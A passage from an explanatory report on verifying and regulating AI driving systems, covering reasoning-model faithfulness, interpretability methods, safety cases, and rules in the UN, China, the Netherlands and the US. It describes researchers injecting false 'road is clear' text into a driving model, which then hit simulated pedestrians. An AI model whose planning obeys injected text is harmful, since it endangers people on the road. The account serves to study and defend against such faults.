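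Nguyen and colleagues then put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped without the false text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car, which fills much more of the image.

These samples are small, and CARLA's images look different from the real footage that Nvidia used for training. Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to matter less when the model can interpret the images well, so they treat the measured effects as upper limits. But the experiment does show that the meaning of the text can influence the car in closed-loop driving. It also shows that a faithful explanation can be dangerous, because if the text helps control the car, an error in it can cause a crash.

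Alpamayo 1.5 can produce errors in its text without a researcher introducing them. On one empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four runs while generating text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

### Using the text as an alarm

Even if the text doesn't control the path, a mismatch between them might signal trouble. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 plans that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulations of real drives. They first checked the text against the scene, without looking at the path. A third of the texts were unusable, mostly because they relied on something that wasn't there or that the images didn't clearly show. The text was usable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane-changing cases.

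Of the 100 usable texts, 26 didn't match their paths. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A perfect detector of mismatches would therefore have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. The automatic detectors were less accurate, and worked best when they received the path's position relative to the lane as well as its raw coordinates.

This is one of the clearest cases in which stated reasons helped to identify unsafe plans, but it is still far from a safety guarantee. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary driving. They tested the detectors on recorded plans, so the results show which plans an alarm would have flagged, but not whether a car could have acted on the alarm in time. This kind of alarm also can't detect a wrong plan that matches a wrong reason, such as a plan to overtake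 towards an oncoming car when the text recommends overtaking.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports another possible warning sign, a change in the driving model's stated reason for its plan. The experiment applied eight kinds of sensor disturbance to 1,996 driving clips. The planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average when a disturbance changed Alpamayo-R1's stated reason, and by 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. A severe disturbance probably affects both the reason and the path, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. A car in real fog also has no clear image of the same scene to compare with, so it can't directly check whether the fog changed the stated reason.

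Newer models may behave differently. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news report, describes Nvidia's release of Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use in August 2026. According to the report, the model gives reasons for its decisions, among other outputs meant to help developers check them. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that a model in a car also has to work within the limits of the car's computer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a faster model may keep the better driving that came from training on reasons even if its stated reasons are no longer faithful. Developers would therefore have to repeat these tests for each version they deploy.

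### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a network directly. A probe is a small model trained to predict a meaningful quantity, such as the gap to the car ahead, from those numbers. A concept layer makes the network calculate named quantities, such as "pedestrian ahead", before it chooses an action. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the internal numbers into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that people can recognise what each pattern represents.

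These methods all suggest explanations that still need to be tested. With a concept layer, for example, an engineer can set "pedestrian ahead" to zero and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, the network must be getting the information in some other way. But an engineer can learn little from one changed braking decision about how much that value matters for safety over a whole drive.

Gross and Spieker (2024) measure that in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, though only for very small systems. Their method, VERINTER, needs a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states.

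1. Starting from the initial state, a program asks the policy for its action and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this until it has found all the states the policy can reach.
2. The model checker Storm calculates the exact probability of an event such as a collision.
3. The program removes some of the network's connections by setting their weights to zero.
4. It rebuilds the set of reachable states for the altered policy and calculates the probability again.

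The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of those connections on safety. Gross and Spieker also use the method to remove one input at a time, by cutting all the connections from it. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the original policy avoided collisions with probability 0.68, which fell to 0.25 without the input labelled x, presumably a horizontal position. In a road-crossing game, removing one input reduced the probability of a safe crossing only from 0.99 to 0.98. A simulated taxi completed two jobs with certainty whether or not it received one of the passenger's coordinates.

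Unlike test drives, these results have no sampling error, but they need careful interpretation. Cutting an input's connections has the same effect as always setting that input to zero, so the altered policy may act on a false value instead of doing without the information. One input can also substitute for another. If a car receives both the distance to the car ahead and the time gap, removing either one might change nothing even though removing both would make it crash. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs to test, and larger groups could matter too.

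VERINTER gives a guarantee for the policy if the model of the environment is correct. That guarantee comes from the model checker and would be the same without removing any connections. The explanation adds a list of the inputs that matter most, which engineers could use to decide which sensors need a backup. Using the method on real traffic would be much harder because even a few cars have too many joint states, which also makes shields hard to compute there.

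### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation also has to be useful to the person who receives it. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *xSRL* with a graph of grouped situations, similar to the one that Le and colleagues checked for paths to unsafe states. The *xSRL* graph also includes estimates of future reward and risk for each group and shows whether each action served the task or safety.

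In a study with nine conditions, people understood the agents better with a graph than with explanations of single decisions. But the new graphs, which included risk estimates, did no better than an earlier version without them. This matters because the estimates were supposed to help people judge safety. People may have learned most of what they needed from the overall pattern of behaviour.

The risk estimates were more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues used them to find the situations in which a policy was most vulnerable, then interfered with its actions there. At an attack rate of 50 percent, the policy's safety fell by about 72 percent. They then made the policy much safer by adding a shield and a separate safe policy.

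Understanding an agent in a study is also very different from taking over a moving car. At 30 metres per second, a driver who spends two seconds reading a one-sentence explanation travels 60 metres. A plausible but wrong explanation might even reassure a driver who would otherwise have braked. Explanations are probably more useful to an engineer who has hours to study a recorded drive, as the investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes did.

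### From an explanation to a test

Engineers get the most from an explanation when they turn it into a hypothesis they can test independently. If a heat map suggests that a policy uses the dashboard, they can cover the dashboard and see how the car drives. If a text explanation gives a stopped truck as the reason for moving right, they can remove the truck from the images. Faults found this way can also lead to new rules. After the crashes reported by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, an obvious rule would be that text generated by the model must never cancel braking for a detected pedestrian. A run-time filter could enforce that rule as long as the car detects the pedestrian.

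An explanation describes what the network did in the situations engineers examined, but a safety guarantee must also cover situations they didn't examine. Suppose engineers test an explanation in 300 randomly chosen scenes and it is right every time. By the 3/n rule, it could still be wrong in up to 1 percent of similar scenes, and the result doesn't apply to other kinds of scenes. Even if an explanation is always right, the decision it explains may be bad.

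The simulated crashes show that a limited set of tests can easily mislead. False text never made Alpamayo 1.5 hit the stopped car, so an engineer who had tested only that obstacle could have concluded that the cameras always override the text, and would have missed the danger to a pedestrian at the kerb.

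## How standards and regulators combine the evidence

A company with a learned planner may have a proof about its run-time filter, a million simulated encounters, a crash record and some tested explanations. These support different claims, and a safety case is a written argument for what they establish together. It starts from a claim about the whole car, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Nuclear and railway engineers used safety cases long before carmakers did.

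### One branch of a safety case

Suppose the top claim is that a driverless car is acceptably safe on motorways free of snow and ice. A claim below it might be that the car hits the vehicle ahead at most once per million kilometres. A learned planner drives the car, and a filter based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety brakes whenever the gap becomes too small.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
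| With correct inputs, the filter brakes in time | Computer-checked proof of the safe distance | The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² |
| The program calculates that distance correctly | Computer-checked proof about the code | The compiler and chip work as specified |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more | Brake tests on wet roads | The car never drives on ice |
| The sensors measure the gap and speeds well enough | 600 staged emergency stops without a failure | Staged stops resemble real ones |
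| The planner seldom makes the filter brake | Simulation, test drives and tested explanations | The tests cover the traffic the car will meet |

The figure of 600 comes from the 3/n rule. Suppose the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop once every 10,000 kilometres, and the car is at risk only then. The target allows one collision in 100 such stops. The engineers allot half of this allowance, one failure in 200 stops, to the sensors and keep the rest for weak brakes and for vehicles ahead that brake unusually hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that the sensors fail in no more than one stop in 200, they need 600 stops without a failure, since 3/600 is 1/200.

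The car would have to drive about 6 million kilometres on the road to encounter that many cases. Because the claim has been divided, testers can produce them on a test track in weeks, but the claim then rests on the assumption that a dummy vehicle is as hard to detect in low sun as a real lorry.

Only the last row concerns the learned planner. That row matters because a planner that keeps triggering the filter would make the car brake suddenly in front of other traffic. If the filter often intervenes under bridges, and a heat map explaining the planner's output suggests that it is reacting to shadows, engineers can edit out the shadows and see whether the interventions stop. This test may identify the cause of a fault, but it doesn't support the figure of one in 200.

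A safety case can also fail because a branch of its argument is missing. Cruise could have had good evidence for every claim about avoiding collisions but no claim about a person trapped under the car. Companies have a motive not to look for such gaps. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan and killed 14 people, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

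### Voluntary standards

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman, the critic of Waymo's crash comparisons, led its drafting. The standard lists many topics that a safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no test. An assessor independent of the developers reviews the case. Once the car is in use, the company must also monitor measurements that would reveal if any claim in the safety case is false.

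ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs even when nothing is broken, as in the Uber crash in Tempe. Engineers test the car in known hazardous scenarios. They also search for unknown hazards, for example through long test drives and randomised simulation, until the remaining risk meets a criterion the manufacturer has set and justified.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers vehicle components that contain AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the network, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and write an argument that the network meets them. Explainability is one of several properties they may need to consider, but they don't have to use a readable network or any particular method of explanation.

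No authority approves a car under these three documents. A manufacturer can use them to build the case that it submits to a regulator.

### The UN regulation and the Chinese standard

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Its two versions differ in legal effect (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan, and these places recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may turn into domestic law. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29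 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027 for Regulation 185, which fits the six months that countries normally have to object.

The manufacturer must show the approval authority that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It submits a safety case, and the authority audits how the company manages safety. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

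Tests are still part of the evidence. Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a requirement that simulation, track and road tests together give sufficient coverage to support the safety case. Mileage alone would not meet this requirement, but road driving is one of the three required kinds of test, so the company goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

The manufacturer must also state how it measures coverage and what target it has set. The regulation doesn't supply the general coverage criterion that Sifakis found missing, so the authority has to judge each manufacturer's choice. It also has no general criterion for what counts as a careful human driver, so the authority has to judge that case by case too. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept but doesn't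 favor any one approach, so two companies could pass using different models of that driver.

China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and applies from 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which may require a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not require one within their operational design domain. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes an assessment of the safety case as well as conformity tests. TechNode's list of topics in the final text includes driving tasks, human-machine interaction, user notices, safety assurance and remote assistance, but not explanations of the learned component.

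The table compares these documents with the aviation guidance described below.

| Document | Proof | Scenario tests | Field data | Explanation of the network | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Optional | As the argument needs | Required | Optional | Independent assessor |
| ISO 21448 | Optional | Required | Monitoring after release | Not required | Manufacturer, and any regulator that asks |
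| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Tests of the AI component | Monitoring after release | A property to consider | Manufacturer, and any regulator that asks |
| UN Regulation 185 | Optional | Required, with coverage targets | Road tests and reports from use | No specific rule for end-to-end networks | Approval authority |
| GB 44721-2026 | Not a listed topic | Conformity tests | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | Chinese vehicle authorities |
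| EASA guidance | Optional | Tests across the operating conditions | Recording and monitoring | Explicit objectives | EASA |

None of the documents requires a mathematical proof. That is probably sensible while nobody can produce one for a camera-based planner, but it also means a company with a provable filter gets no formal advantage over a company without one.

### Explanations in aviation and on the road

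The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest on explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a person, such as a pilot, or work in a team with one, but not systems that act largely on their own.

Some of its explainability objectives concern engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. The applicant identifies who needs explanations and what for, chooses methods that meet those needs, and ensures the aircraft records the data an investigator would need to reconstruct a decision. Other objectives concern the pilot. For each relevant output, the applicant decides what explanation the pilot needs, how detailed it should be and when it should appear, given how urgent the situation is. The applicant must also ensure the explanation is clear and valid.

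Validity is a demanding requirement that the driving model ORION would probably fail, because the meaning of its text hardly affected its driving. Besides a valid explanation, EASA expects the applicant to provide evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's performance across its operating conditions. EASA has also explored formal verification in a project with Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part. In November 2025, the agency proposed turning its approach into formal specifications.

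Engineers and investigators need explanations of a driverless car's decisions, even though the car has no pilot to read them. In a paper to the UN working group in October 2026, Japan raised three concerns about end-to-end systems, according to the document summaries in GlobalAutoRegs (2026): people can see little of how the systems decide, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements.

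According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested a different approach. Regulators would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, without setting technical requirements for the network. Manufacturers could then update a model without a new approval each time. This would be practical for software that changes every month, although a well-run company could still release a bad update.

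### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take the wheel, so the new rules for driverless cars don't apply. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance.

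RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared these data with those from recent Teslas without the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW also requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

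The public can therefore see how much testing RDW did, but not what the tests found or what counted as a pass. In its April statement, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but by June the wording was "at least as safe". Outsiders cannot tell which claim the data support.

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. Even if the term covers every death, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one death per 8 million kilometres. That is about 18 times the American death rate, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. The record is also for the system and an attentive driver together.

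Tesla argued that publishing the safety documents would expose its commercial secrets. In April 2025, it asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one of the documents, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). RDW says it withheld the information to protect those secrets, not because Tesla asked. Regulators in six other European countries also refuse to release their data, including what RDW gave them.

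Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, says publication is in the public interest. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that people have to trust that RDW "have done their homework". ETSC asked RDW to publish evidence that the system adds safety beyond the automatic braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires. European vehicle-safety lawyers told Kirkham and Mannes (*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, 2026) that RDW was using trade secrecy to withhold far too much.

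Tesla's own research strengthens the case for outside checks. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a European study that Tesla sent to regulators. The study compared Tesla's professional drivers, who used Full Self-Driving, with ordinary owners. The professionals drove too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as honking, hard braking and sharp cornering instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

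Measures used in place of crash counts can be useful if someone has checked that they are related to crashes. The European Commission tested two such measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Honking has no such support. Even a measure that predicts single crashes well may not predict a fleet's crash rate.

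RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's published statistics, and its tests may well have been thorough, but its secrecy is hard to justify in full. Disclosing source code and sensor designs could help a competitor, whereas the pass marks and safety comparison results would reveal little about how the software works. Waymo, for comparison, publishes its mileage and crash counts.

The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). Seven other EU countries had accepted the system by October. A committee of member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety-related changes, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects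 that the committee meets in private and doesn't hear from civil society.

### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer doesn't need federal approval before it sells a car. It certifies for itself that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. Some states also require permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

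Sifakis told 肖 that American companies usually support their safety claims with statistics they publish themselves, and that there are no clear rules for proving safety. He prefers China's combination of written rules and compliance tests, even if it slows the technology down. In the Tesla case, public crash reports give Americans some evidence that Europeans lack, but the reports appear only after the cars are on the road.

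Federal policy may move towards the safety case. NHTSA (2026) sought public comments on the draft UN rules in January, partly to inform possible domestic action. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance and proposed including a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until at least July 2027, and manufacturers would not have to follow the final guidance.
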